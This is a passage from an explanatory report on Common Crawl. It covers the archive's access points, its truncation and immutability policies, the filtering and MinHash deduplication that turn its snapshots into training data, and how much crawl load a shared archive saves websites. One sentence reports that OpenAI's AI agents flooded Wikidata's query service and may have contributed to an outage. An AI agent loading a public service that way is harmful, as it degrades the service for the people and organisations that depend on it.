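Since April 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has also hosted a partial copy of the archive. The copy has the same folder layout as S3, requires no Amazon account, and has faster access points in the eastern United States and western Europe. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket* (2026) calls the copy an early experiment and says S3 remains the main source. By September, Common Crawl had added the April, May and June snapshots. Older data is still available only through S3 or HTTPS.

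### What can go wrong

The index server is the part most likely to fail. Common Crawl describes it as "frequently abused" and limits how fast anyone can query it. A client that sends too many requests gets a 503 error, and the server may block its IP address for 24 hours. Common Crawl asks users to send one query at a time, pause between queries and not hide behind proxy networks. The columnar table is better for looking up thousands of URLs, and users can also download it and search it on their own machines.

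CCBot stops downloading a page at a fixed size, partly because some addresses, such as radio streams, never end, so some archived pages are incomplete. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until the March 2025 snapshot raised it to 5 MiB. Web pages are usually smaller than that, but PDFs often aren't, and cutting off a PDF removes the table that locates its contents, which is stored at the end of the file. The archive is meant to save people from downloading pages again from the original sites, but *Archiving enriched common crawl data?* (Allison, 2022) describes taking 6 million PDFs from one 2020 snapshot and having to do that for another 2 million because they were cut off. A researcher at the University of Edinburgh had done the same with a 2019 snapshot.

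Nagel replied that the limit made the crawler much simpler, because the crawler has to hold many unfinished downloads in memory at once and the limit keeps them small. The limit also caps how much space one site can take up. A domain with an allowance of 2,000 pages could fill at most about 2 GiB under the 1 MiB limit. If each file could be 1 GiB, as Allison had suggested for a special crawl, the same domain could fill 2 TiB, at a time when a whole monthly crawl was under 100 TiB. Under the present limit, it could fill at most about 10 GiB.

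The WARC header and both forms of the index mark records that CCBot cut short, so a user can leave them out before downloading anything. Common Crawl didn't mark them reliably in its early snapshots, so an empty truncation field there may mean that the page is complete or that nobody recorded whether it was.

WET files made before November 2016 can contain garbled text, because a bug stopped the software that makes them from detecting character sets properly. A character set is the table that assigns a number to each letter so that computers can store text. Pages that didn't use UTF-8, now the usual character set, could be converted incorrectly. English text was affected least, since nearly all character sets use the same numbers for unaccented Latin letters. The WARC files still hold the original bytes, so users can convert them again with better software.

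The same page may also appear more than once. Identical copies have identical checksums, so a program can find them from the index alone. Near-identical copies are harder to find because their checksums differ. For example, the two captures of the "Get Started" page were made less than two days apart, one with "www" in the address and one without. Their compressed lengths differ by only 20 bytes, but a program that compared only checksums would keep both.

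### Why published files don't change

Common Crawl's archive is append-only, so each crawl adds new files and leaves the old ones in place. Common Crawl describes the files as immutable, meaning their bytes don't change after publication. The file name, offset and length that a researcher wrote down in 2018 should therefore still lead to the same page today.

The index depends on each record keeping its position. If someone cut the "Get Started" record out of its file, every later record would start 12,695 bytes earlier, and the index would give the wrong position for roughly 18,000 other pages. The deleted page's title, links and text would also remain in the WAT and WET files.

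Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) says the organisation cannot edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". The WARC standard doesn't prevent an archive from replacing a file, though an edited file would no longer match its original checksums or index. Common Crawl could overwrite a record with filler of the same length, which would leave every other record in place, or it could rewrite the file and rebuild the index. Leaving files unchanged is a policy, and it would take a lot of work to abandon because of how the files and index fit together. Common Crawl seems to have kept to it. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that a journalist at The Atlantic checked when each file was last changed and found no content file that appeared to have been modified since 2016.

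The policy also keeps mistakes in the archive. The WARC files from August 2018 have an extra line break before each page and give lengths that are two bytes off. Common Crawl warns users instead of replacing the files. In April 2026, it corrected a header in its revisit records, but only from that snapshot onward (*April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

Outsiders can now check whether an archived page has changed. *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) describes how Project Timestamper recorded a fingerprint of the whole archive, 339 billion captures, in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. The index already contains a checksum for every capture, so instead of processing the pages, the project computed and recorded a checksum for each of the index's 134 million blocks. Checking a page takes a few seconds. The method can't show whether anyone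 altered a page before 26 September 2026, when the record was made. A page that changes after that date will fail the check, whether someone forged it or Common Crawl deleted it at the owner's request.

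## Turning a snapshot into training text

Baack points out that Common Crawl doesn't curate its archive for AI training, so its users have to filter it themselves. A developer who does this has to decide how to extract the text from each page, which languages to keep, which pages are worth training on and how to handle duplicates. Baack found that developers more often reuse or recreate a version that someone else has already filtered.

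The pipeline behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the best-documented recent ones. The team began with 252.6 billion captures from 104 snapshots dated 2013 to 2024. Text from about one capture in 80 went into the final training mix.

### Extracting the text

A developer can use the ready-made text in Common Crawl's WET files or extract the text again from the WARC files. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports that the team building a Turkish model rejected the WET files because they contained leftover menus and other clutter. The team instead fetched only the Turkish pages from the WARC files and ran them through trafilatura, a program designed to extract a page's main text.

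WARC files also keep information that exists only in a page's code. FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages from Common Crawl, preserves formulas that plain-text extraction tends to scramble. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection that keeps only pages carrying a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the work on certain conditions. The software finds the licence by reading the structure of the whole page. Earlier collections mostly searched for the address "creativecommons.org", which can also appear on a page where the licence covers only a single photograph.

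Extraction programs may mistakenly leave in a cookie notice, or cut a table or discussion that a reader would count as part of the page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a small classifier trained to go through the text line by line and delete whatever doesn't belong to the main document.

For this step, the Olmo team lists WARC files as the source in the main text of its report but WET files in the appendix. WARC is more likely, because the team's extraction tool, Resiliparse, removes a page's code, which WET files no longer contain.

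### Identifying the language

Most pipelines use a small program to guess each page's language and keep the page if the confidence score is high enough. The Olmo team kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. Language filtering works well for English but much less well for languages with little text online.

In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these programs on web text. Several of the researchers work for Common Crawl. More than 80 volunteers, working mostly in their own languages, labelled 373,230 lines from Common Crawl pages and a related dataset, covering 109 languages and dialects. The researchers then gave each program an F1 score out of 100, which combines how much of a language's text the program finds with how often it is right when it reports that language.

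All eight programs did worse on lines of web text than on a standard test of professionally translated sentences, even counting only the languages each program supports. GlotLID, which supports the most languages, fell from 96.5 to 68.6. CLD2, an older program from Google, did best on web text with 79.3, but it supports only 68 of the 109 languages. The two tests cover different sets of languages, which may explain part of the drop.

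Another reason is the text developers used to train the programs. For many small languages, the only text available in quantity is religious, mainly Bible translations. A program trained on scripture may not recognise a forum post in the same language.

These scores may overstate how well the programs work. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three of the eight programs to choose which pages to show the volunteers, so the volunteers saw little of the text those programs couldn't recognise. Large language models don't solve the problem either. In a smaller comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5 on 76 widely supported languages, but 66.6 against 90.6 on African languages.

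Language-labeling errors do the most damage when a language is rare. Suppose a language makes up 0.02 percent of a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, or 440,000 pages. A program that wrongly gives that label to 0.1 percent of the other pages will add 2.2 million wrong ones, so five out of six pages in the resulting collection would be in another language.

### Dropping unwanted and low-quality pages

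The simplest filter checks web addresses. The Olmo team removed pages whose addresses contained words from two existing blocklists for spam and adult sites, which cut about 1 percent of its captures. For its C4 dataset, Google also checked the text and dropped any page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Baack reports that the list targets pornography but also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. The Mozilla Foundation adds that filters aimed at pornography and menus leave in many other kinds of harmful text.

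The next step is to filter the text with simple rules. The Olmo team removed pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, or that had too few letters and digits. It also deleted lines containing phrases such as "items in cart". These rules are easy to understand and take little compute, but they don't separate good articles from bad ones of the same length.

To select pages, developers use a quality classifier, a program trained on examples of text they want and text they don't. It scores each page, and the developers keep the pages above a threshold. The choice of examples determines what counts as quality. EleutherAI, a research group, built the web portion of its 2020 dataset, The Pile, with a classifier that favoured text resembling pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Baack objects that Reddit users are a fairly uniform group and that some belong to toxic communities.

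A classifier can also give high scores for the wrong features. For its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA translated web pages from nine languages into English and scored the results with classifiers. After training had begun, NVIDIA found that some everyday conversations and advertisements had received high scores.

Researchers disagree about how much filtering helps. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that quality filters improved models on nearly all tasks, with gains of 1 to 6 percent on most types of question answering, even though they left less text to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a pool of about 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, one of which reproduced the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, and kept only 13 percent of the tokens. The larger models did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any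 of the filtered versions.

The amount of available text probably explains much of the disagreement. The pool in the 2026 experiment was tiny. A single snapshot yields about 200 billion tokens of English before quality filtering, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A developer with trillions of tokens can discard most of them and still have enough. With a small pool, strict filtering leaves so little text that the model trains on the same few pages repeatedly.

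The Olmo team tested ways to select 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Repeating the best 5 percent several times and filling the rest of the quota with single copies of lower-ranked pages gave better results than keeping the top quarter.

### Removing duplicates

The same page often turns up unchanged in one snapshot after another, and the same press release may appear on hundreds of sites. Duplicates waste computing time and make a model more likely to memorise a passage word for word.

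Checksums of the text are enough to find exact copies, but near-copies need another method. The usual choice is MinHash.

MinHash estimates how much two documents overlap. For example, one document might contain the text "the café is open until six today" and another "the café is open until six tomorrow". Cutting both into overlapping three-word pieces gives six different pieces in total, four of which appear in both documents. The overlap, known as the Jaccard similarity, is 4/6, or about 0.67.

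A hash function turns each piece into a number that looks random but is always the same for that piece. For each document, MinHash applies several hash functions to the pieces and keeps only the smallest number from each function.

| Piece | In A | In B | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the café is | yes | yes | 41 | 73 | 25 |
| café is open | yes | yes | 17 | 29 | 81 |
| is open until | yes | yes | 88 | 56 | 9 |
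| open until six | yes | yes | 35 | 90 | 66 |
| until six today | yes | no | 62 | 12 | 38 |
| until six tomorrow | no | yes | 54 | 47 | 70 |
| **Smallest in A** | | | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| **Smallest in B** | | | 17 | 29 | 9 |

The smallest numbers match for two of the three functions, which gives an estimate of 0.67. This works because each of the six pieces is equally likely to get the lowest number. The two documents have the same minimum if and only if that piece is one of the four they share, so the chance of a match is exactly the Jaccard similarity. The estimate here is rough because it uses only three functions, and a few hundred would give a good one.

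A few hundred numbers can stand in for a document of any length, but comparing every pair would still be impossible. The Olmo team had 12.7 billion documents left at this stage, which makes about 8 × 10^19 pairs. It therefore computed 286 numbers per document and divided them into 26 bands of 11. Two documents become candidates only if all 11 numbers match in at least one band, and a program can find such matches by sorting. For documents with similarity s, the chance of becoming candidates is

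1 − (1 − s^11)^26

This comes to 9 percent at a similarity of 0.6, 90 percent at 0.8 and more than 99.9 percent at 0.9. The team then checked the candidates more carefully and kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies.

Some duplicates remain. The team split its documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If it assigned documents to the parts at random, two near-copies would land in the same part only one time in 32, so MinHash would usually miss a page's only near-copy. The method works better on pages with hundreds of copies.

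MinHash also misses a repeated passage inside otherwise different pages. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that a drop-down menu listing the months appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. The model's developers found the repetition only by searching for identical strings of any length at any position. The Olmo team ran a similar search for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, which removed 14 percent of the remaining text but almost no whole documents.

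### Personal data and benchmark questions

Web pages contain names, addresses and phone numbers, and a model may reproduce them. Some developers, such as the MoganBert-TR team, hide these details before training. The Olmo team describes a step for personal data in the PDFs it collected itself, but none for its Common Crawl pages.

Simple pattern matching isn't enough to filter the PDFs, because a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, though only the paper was meant for the public. The team therefore used a language model to classify each document by type, then removed the 4.9 percent of PDFs that contained personal data and weren't meant for publication.

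Developers also try to remove questions that appear in benchmarks, the fixed tests they use to compare models. A model that has seen the questions in training may recall the answers, which inflates its score. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed every document that shared 13 consecutive words or tokens with a question from any of its benchmarks. This eliminated 2.3 million documents, or 0.4 percent of its tokens. The filter can still miss a page that words a question differently.

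Quality filters can make benchmark contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English and French models, mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The classifier from DCLM, a widely used dataset, placed every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5 percent. The Allen Institute had used this classifier for its previous model, OLMo 2. A developer who kept only the top 5 percent would keep all of those questions and discard 95 percent of everything else, making the questions about 20 times more common in the training text.

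The likely cause is the classifier's training examples. DCLM's developers trained it on chatbot instructions and on answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and exam questions with worked solutions look much like both. The Gaperon team's own classifier, trained on broader ratings of clarity and accuracy, didn't favour the questions in the same way. The experiment used only 35 questions, enough to show a strong tendency but not to measure it precisely.

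The same researchers searched the training data of two generations of OLMo models for questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They found 1 percent of the questions in the first generation's data and 24 percent in the second's. Some matches are false positives, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places. The two generations also used different sources, so the classifier may not account for the whole increase.

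*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports far less contamination. In four training datasets, its researchers found matches for fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions in nine of twelve benchmarks. But they scanned at most a million documents from each dataset, while the Gaperon team searched all of OLMo 2's training data, so both results could be right.

Developers also have a reason to leave the questions in. The Gaperon team left them in its own data because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers might have done the same.

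### How much text survives

The Olmo team published counts for most stages of its work.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Captures from 104 snapshots | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rules on addresses, text and language | 38.7 | 15.3% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
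| Used in the final mix | 3.15 | 1.2% |

The length limits removed the most documents, about 103 billion. The limits on symbols removed 56 billion and the repetition check 32 billion. The number a filter removes depends heavily on its place in the sequence. The English filter removed only 6 billion, even though less than half of Common Crawl is in English, so the earlier rules must have already removed most pages in other languages.

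Developers choose the order of filters mainly to save computing time. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) recommends running fast filters first, so that slower ones, such as repetition checks, have fewer pages to process. The Olmo team's filtering before deduplication took about 1,030 hours on large rented machines and cost roughly $11,300.

The remaining 9.7 billion documents contained 8.14 trillion tokens. The team sorted them into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which mixture gave the best benchmark results. The resulting mix has much more science and software than the web. It contains 4.51 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, which is 76 percent of the pretraining data. That total includes repeats, because the team allowed its best pages to appear up to seven times.

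Developers working in languages other than English can end up with very little text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes preparing one snapshot to train a German model. Of the snapshot's 2.3 billion documents, 1.87 million remained, or 0.08 percent. If German made up about 5.6 percent of the snapshot, as it did of Common Crawl's 2022 data, about one in 70 German pages was kept.

### Datasets that other developers reuse

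Few teams repeat all this work, because others have published their results. Each of the main derived datasets added to the methods of earlier ones.

| Dataset | Year | Developer | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | Google | One snapshot, simple rules and a list of banned words |
| The Pile | 2020 | EleutherAI | Filtered web text combined with books, papers and code |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | Web text alone, with strict rules and heavy deduplication |
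| FineWeb | 2024 | Hugging Face | Open pipeline, now more than 18.5 trillion tokens |
| DCLM | 2024 | DataComp-LM, a research collaboration | A shared pool of raw text on which teams can compare filters |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | NVIDIA | Text from 99 snapshots in five quality levels, plus machine-written text |

Paris and colleagues note that these datasets all use Common Crawl as it is and compete on filtering. Filtering cannot recover a page that CCBot never fetched, so any page missing from the archive is also missing from every dataset made from it.

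Developers who reuse a dataset also inherit the choices made in building it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) relied on existing filtering by combining DCLM's filtered text with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated as educational. It kept only the FineWeb-Edu documents that scored 3 or higher, about a quarter of them, and didn't check for duplicates between the two collections, although both come from Common Crawl. The MobileLLM-R2 team removed duplicates from a larger mix that also included Olmo 3's web text. This cut 11.6 percent of the mix's tokens, most of them copies shared by the Common Crawl datasets. Derived datasets also don't change when a site owner later opts out of Common Crawl.

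### Common Crawl's share of a model's training data

Baack puts Common Crawl's share of the tokens in GPT-3's training data at more than 80 percent, while other accounts say 60 percent. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The Common Crawl data that OpenAI collected for GPT-3 came to 45 terabytes compressed before filtering. OpenAI's paper on the model lists 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text, 82 percent of a collection of 499 billion. OpenAI considered some of the smaller sources better and sampled them more heavily, so Common Crawl supplied only 60 percent of the training mix. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, so about 180 billion came from Common Crawl, less than half of the filtered text available. Wikipedia supplied 3 percent of the mix from only 3 billion tokens, so the model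 was trained on each article about three times.

OpenAI published no breakdown of GPT-4's training data. When NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC, it noted that little was known about the exact makeup of the 15 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama models. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether a company uses Common Crawl, its own crawler or both.

Some developers of open models describe the Common Crawl data they used. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team used data up to October 2025. The Nemotron 3 Nano team used 110 snapshots, the latest from mid-2025, and had a language model rewrite fairly high-quality pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports using 4.28 trillion tokens from the human-written part of Nemotron-CC.

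Rewriting makes Common Crawl's share harder to define. The model produced the 2.1 trillion tokens by rewriting Common Crawl pages, so a developer could reasonably count them as either web text or synthetic text.

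## Working out how much load a shared crawl takes off a site

The Allen Institute built Olmo 3's web text from 252.6 billion captures stored by Common Crawl, so the original sites served no extra requests. This reduced a site's load only if the institute would otherwise have fetched that site's pages itself. Measuring how much load a shared crawl takes off a site therefore requires estimating how much crawling would happen without it.

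### The break-even point

Suppose K organisations each crawl a site once a month. Call one organisation's crawl of the site a round, so the site serves K rounds a month. If Common Crawl starts visiting too, the site serves one more round for CCBot, but the K organisations now fetch only what they don't take from the archive. Let σ (sigma) be the share of their fetching that the archive replaces. The site then serves

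1 + (1 − σ)K

rounds. Subtracting this from K gives a saving of σK − 1 rounds, so a shared crawl lightens the load only if σK is more than 1. With ten organisations, the result depends heavily on σ.

| Share replaced (σ) | Rounds without the archive | Rounds with the archive | Change in load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 80% less |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 + 7 = 8 | 20% less |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 | 5% more |

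The break-even value of σ is 0.1 for ten organisations and 0.5 for two. If only one organisation crawls the site, the archive can at best leave the load unchanged. K includes only organisations that would have crawled the site anyway.

The formula counts CCBot's visit as a full round, which overstates the load it adds to a large site, where CCBot fetches only a sample of the pages. Suppose it fetches a tenth of them. If ten organisations used all of those copies and fetched the other pages themselves, they would send 9 rounds and CCBot would add 0.1, for a total of 9.1 instead of 10. If they ignored the copies, the total would be 10.1. A crawl this partial adds very little load, but it cuts the total by only 9 percent even if all ten organisations use every copy.

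### What a round costs a site

The November 2026 snapshot averages about 53 pages of 44 KB per host, or 2.3 MB. At one request every five seconds, CCBot can collect them in under five minutes. If ten organisations each wanted the same 53 pages and σ were 0.9, the archive would spare the host 8 rounds of crawling, or about 19 MB a month, which few site owners would notice.

Large sites have much more to gain or lose. The July 2026 snapshot held an estimated 3.7 million pages from wikipedia.org, or about 163 GB at the average page size. Avoiding 8 crawls of that size would save Wikipedia 1.3 TB of traffic.

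Bytes are a poor measure of server load, though, because a server does far more work for some pages than others. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which are data centres near readers. If someone in the region has recently opened an article, the nearest cache sends the stored copy. Otherwise the request goes to a core data centre, which looks the page up and sends it back.

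Human readers tend to want the same articles at the same time, while crawlers fetch everything, including articles that nobody has opened for months. Bots made about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of the resource-intensive traffic that reached its core data centres, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). On those figures, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be served from the core data centres.

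Pages that a server builds on request put even more load on it. A site that hosts software code, for example, may let visitors compare any two versions of a file. A file with 1,000 versions has 499,500 possible comparisons, each at its own address, and a crawler that follows every link will request them all. A cache doesn't help, since hardly anyone requests the same comparison twice.

Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, has a public query service. In October 2026 Wikimedia announced that AI agents operated by OpenAI had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries and crawled millions of pages. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks the traffic may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. An archive of web pages couldn't have spared Wikimedia those queries, because the service computes each answer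 only when it receives the query.

### Crawler traffic in 2025 and 2026

The available measurements come from site owners' logs and from content delivery networks such as Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver pages for many sites and can count the requests.

Wikimedia's staff became suspicious when they saw that only a fraction of the traffic reaching the core data centres ran the pages' scripts, as a browser would. After a closer look, they concluded that bots accounted for at least 65 percent of that data-centre traffic. This kind of check could easily miss a bot that drives a real browser.

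They also found that bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because automated programs were copying Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million files. This left less room for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled and filled a few of Wikimedia's internet connections for about an hour.

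Much smaller sites have trouble too. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined the logs of the Community Science Institute, a nonprofit that publishes water quality data for New York State. The site had over 150,000 page hits in 20 days, and the server became slower for human visitors. The study estimates from patterns in the logs that 80 to 95 percent of the hits came from bots. One reason is that traffic from around the world was unlikely to come from people looking for local water data.

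The institute's hits average one every 11.5 seconds, which is slower than CCBot alone may visit a single host. Either the requests came in bursts or the pages took a lot of processing to build, so an average like this is a poor guide to whether a site can cope.

Some commercial crawlers go much faster than CCBot. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports 214 bot page loads for every human one on its database of charitable donations, which has 1.5 million pages. It also reports that one Amazon crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day before the site's owner blocked it. CCBot waits five seconds between requests, which limits it to 17,280 pages a day. Open-source projects report similar trouble, and Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) names the code-hosting platform SourceHut among those affected.

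These sites may be unusual, since owners without a crawler problem have no reason to write about one. Networks such as Fastly handle traffic for a broader range of sites. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) attributes 49 percent of requests to bots, across trillions of requests in January 2026. Bots made 47 percent of the requests that Fastly could answer from its caches, but 60 percent of those that reached customers' own servers. The gap is in the same direction as Wikimedia's, but smaller.

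Fastly could verify the identity of only 1 percent of the bots' requests. The rest came from unidentified programs, including price scrapers, attackers and ordinary software clients. AI companies' declared bots made up 8 percent of the verified requests, or less than one in a thousand of all bot requests. Fastly sells tools for controlling bots, so it has an interest in presenting most of them as unwanted. Still, by its count, any ranking of crawlers by name can cover only a small share of bot requests.

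The declared part of crawler traffic is growing. Cloudflare found that requests from AI and search crawlers rose 18 percent between May 2024 and May 2025 across a fixed group of customers, which kept new customers from inflating the result. TechRadar's *AI traffic is fundamentally changing how the Internet operates* (2026) reports that AI requests on Fastly's network rose about 30 percent in the first five months of 2026.

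### CCBot's share

CCBot is hard to find in the published rankings. The table compares three counts: Cloudflare's for May 2025, from *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025); Cloudflare's for the third quarter of 2026, quoted in TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026); and Fastly's, which covers only AI crawlers. Each count covers a different group of crawlers, so differences across a row don't show a trend. A dash means the list doesn't name the crawler.

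| Crawler | Operator | Cloudflare, May 2025 | Cloudflare, Q3 2026 | Fastly, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | 50% | 23.80% | – |
| GoogleOther | Google | 4.3% | – | 36% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 8.7% | 7.88% | – |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 7.7% | 8.05% | – |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 5.4% | 13.23% | – |
| Meta's AI crawler | Meta | – | 13.28% | 28% |
| PetalBot | Huawei | – | – | 18% |
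| CCBot | Common Crawl | – | – | – |

CCBot isn't on Cloudflare's 2025 list of 20 crawlers. The last crawlers on the list had about 0.1 percent each, which suggests that CCBot had less. But the list also leaves out Meta's crawler, which Cloudflare ranks third among AI crawlers elsewhere in the post, so CCBot's absence doesn't prove that its share was small.

The only direct figure comes from Known Agents, a company that tracks automated visitors on thousands of websites. Its page *What is CCBot?* reports that CCBot accounted for 0.1084 percent of all traffic on those sites, including human visits, as of 29 October 2026. The company's *What is GPTBot?* gives 0.2680 percent for OpenAI's crawler, about two and a half times as much.

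Data from Cloudflare suggests a far wider gap. Googlebot reached more than 700 times as many different pages as CCBot and 1.76 times as many as GPTBot, according to the *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, an outside analysis, so GPTBot would have reached about 400 times as many as CCBot. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of sites. CCBot takes a few pages from each of 41 million hosts, so on a small site it can look nearly as active as GPTBot, which takes far more pages from large sites. CCBot also crawls for about two weeks a month, so its count depends on the dates measured.

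Common Crawl's own totals give a check that doesn't depend on anyone's ranking. CCBot collected 2.2 billion pages from the whole web in November 2026. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, which Petrillo and Müller presented at an internet standards meeting in 2025, puts traffic to Wikimedia's sites at about 25 billion page views a month. If 35 percent of those come from bots, Wikimedia serves bots about four times as many pages a month as CCBot collects. The July 2026 snapshot has 3.7 million pages from wikipedia.org, equal to about one for every 7,000 of Wikimedia's monthly page views.

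CCBot therefore accounts for only a small part of the crawling load by any of these measures, and the archive would need to replace only a little other crawling to offset it. Noticeably reducing the load on sites would take much more, because the big crawlers would have to fetch less.

### Whether the archive replaces other crawling

Several of the companies that have used Common Crawl also run large crawlers. OpenAI used the archive to train GPT-3 in 2020, and by May 2025 its GPTBot was the third-busiest crawler on Cloudflare's list, with four times as many requests as a year earlier. Google made the C4 dataset from a Common Crawl snapshot in 2019, after two decades of crawling the web for its search engine. It probably already held most of those pages. If so, using the archive took no load off the sites.

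This doesn't prove that σ is zero. Without the archive, OpenAI might have crawled even more, and many smaller developers might have started their own crawlers. The reasons for crawling suggest when the archive could substitute for a separate crawl.

**Freshness.** Common Crawl published the November snapshot on 23 November, when its pages were between 4 and 17 days old. A search engine needs newer copies of pages that change often. Age matters much less for pretraining, and the Olmo team used snapshots up to 2024. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53 percent of search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. An old copy of those pages would have been enough, but the crawler couldn't know that in advance.

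**Missing pages.** CCBot takes only a sample of each site, so a developer who wants all of a site has to fetch the rest. Sites that block CCBot are missing entirely, and Known Agents finds that 25 percent of the top 1,000 sites do so. Blocking lowers σ less than it seems to, because 23 percent of the 1,000 sites block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. If these are largely the same sites, GPTBot isn't allowed to fetch most of these blocked pages either.

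Because CCBot cuts long files short, the project that took 6 million PDFs from a single snapshot had to fetch another 2 million from their original sites. This is one of the few cases in which σ can be worked out, and its value is 0.75. For that project alone, the sites served 1.25 rounds, compared with one for a direct crawl. A second project with the same needs would have brought the total to 1.5 rounds, compared with 2 for two direct crawls.

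Common Crawl keeps few images and little or no video, so σ is close to zero for the traffic that was growing fastest at Wikimedia.

When someone asks a chatbot a question, it may fetch pages on the spot. These fetches grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. Fastly found that 57 percent of such requests were for content its caches didn't hold, and suggests that many users were asking about topics such as weather, scores and election results.

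A monthly archive is no use for that. But Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that chatbot companies have begun to share fetches among their own users. They set up test pages containing unguessable codes, asked chatbots about the pages and watched the server's log. If a chatbot gave a code that had not appeared in any earlier answer, and the log showed no new request, the chatbot must have read a stored copy.

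OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one account to answer questions from another. Some answers reflected an old version of a page for 30 minutes, and others for a day or more. Each company in effect runs a small shared crawl, which reduces load on the site in the same way as Common Crawl. However, the companies don't share these copies with each other, and xAI sent a median of six requests per question, compared with one for each of the other two.

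The share of crawling that the archive could replace depends on how much crawling is for training. In June 2026, 52 percent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network were for AI training, and over 36 percent came from crawlers that combine training with search or other uses, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. If the archive replaced all of the pure training crawls and nothing else, σ would be 0.52, and a site with ten equally busy crawlers would serve 5.8 rounds. That value of σ is close to an upper limit, unless the mixed crawlers also fetched less. The limit is uncertain because Cloudflare changed how it labels crawlers' purposes twice in three months, as TechnologyChecker warns.

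The real value is likely to be much lower, because the companies with the busiest crawlers have reasons to keep them running. Even teams within one company don't reliably share data. Petrillo and Müller told the same meeting that several teams at a large company may take the same data from Wikimedia because nobody there has an overview of the traffic.

No published study appears to estimate σ for Common Crawl. The nearest evidence is *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), which reviewed papers by academics who measure the web. It judged that around 70 percent of the papers could have used its standardised crawling tool, and that 48 percent of these could have worked from stored copies without any live crawl. Its proposed archive would also record how a page's scripts behave, which Common Crawl's doesn't. The figures describe what researchers could have done, and researchers account for a small part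 of crawler traffic.

An experiment could measure part of σ directly. A hosting company could block CCBot from a random half of its customers' pages for several months and compare other crawlers' requests for the two halves. If crawler operators checked the archive before visiting, the unblocked pages would receive fewer requests than the blocked ones.

That test would miss a developer who never built a crawler because Common Crawl exists, since that developer would visit neither half. To detect these cases, researchers would have to ask developers what they would otherwise have done, or see whether other crawling increased during a long break in Common Crawl's publications. Crawler operators could also publish how many pages they took from the archive and how many they fetched. The Olmo team came close when it reported that 76 percent of its pretraining data came from Common Crawl, but such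 a figure doesn't show whether a team would have crawled for the rest of its needs in the same way.

### When a site publishes its own copy

A site can also offer its own bulk copy. Wikimedia has long published dumps, large files of its projects' text that anyone can download. It also sells a feed, Wikimedia Enterprise, for companies that use a lot of its content. Making the files takes the site a little work, and σ can be high because a dump is complete and comes in an orderly format.

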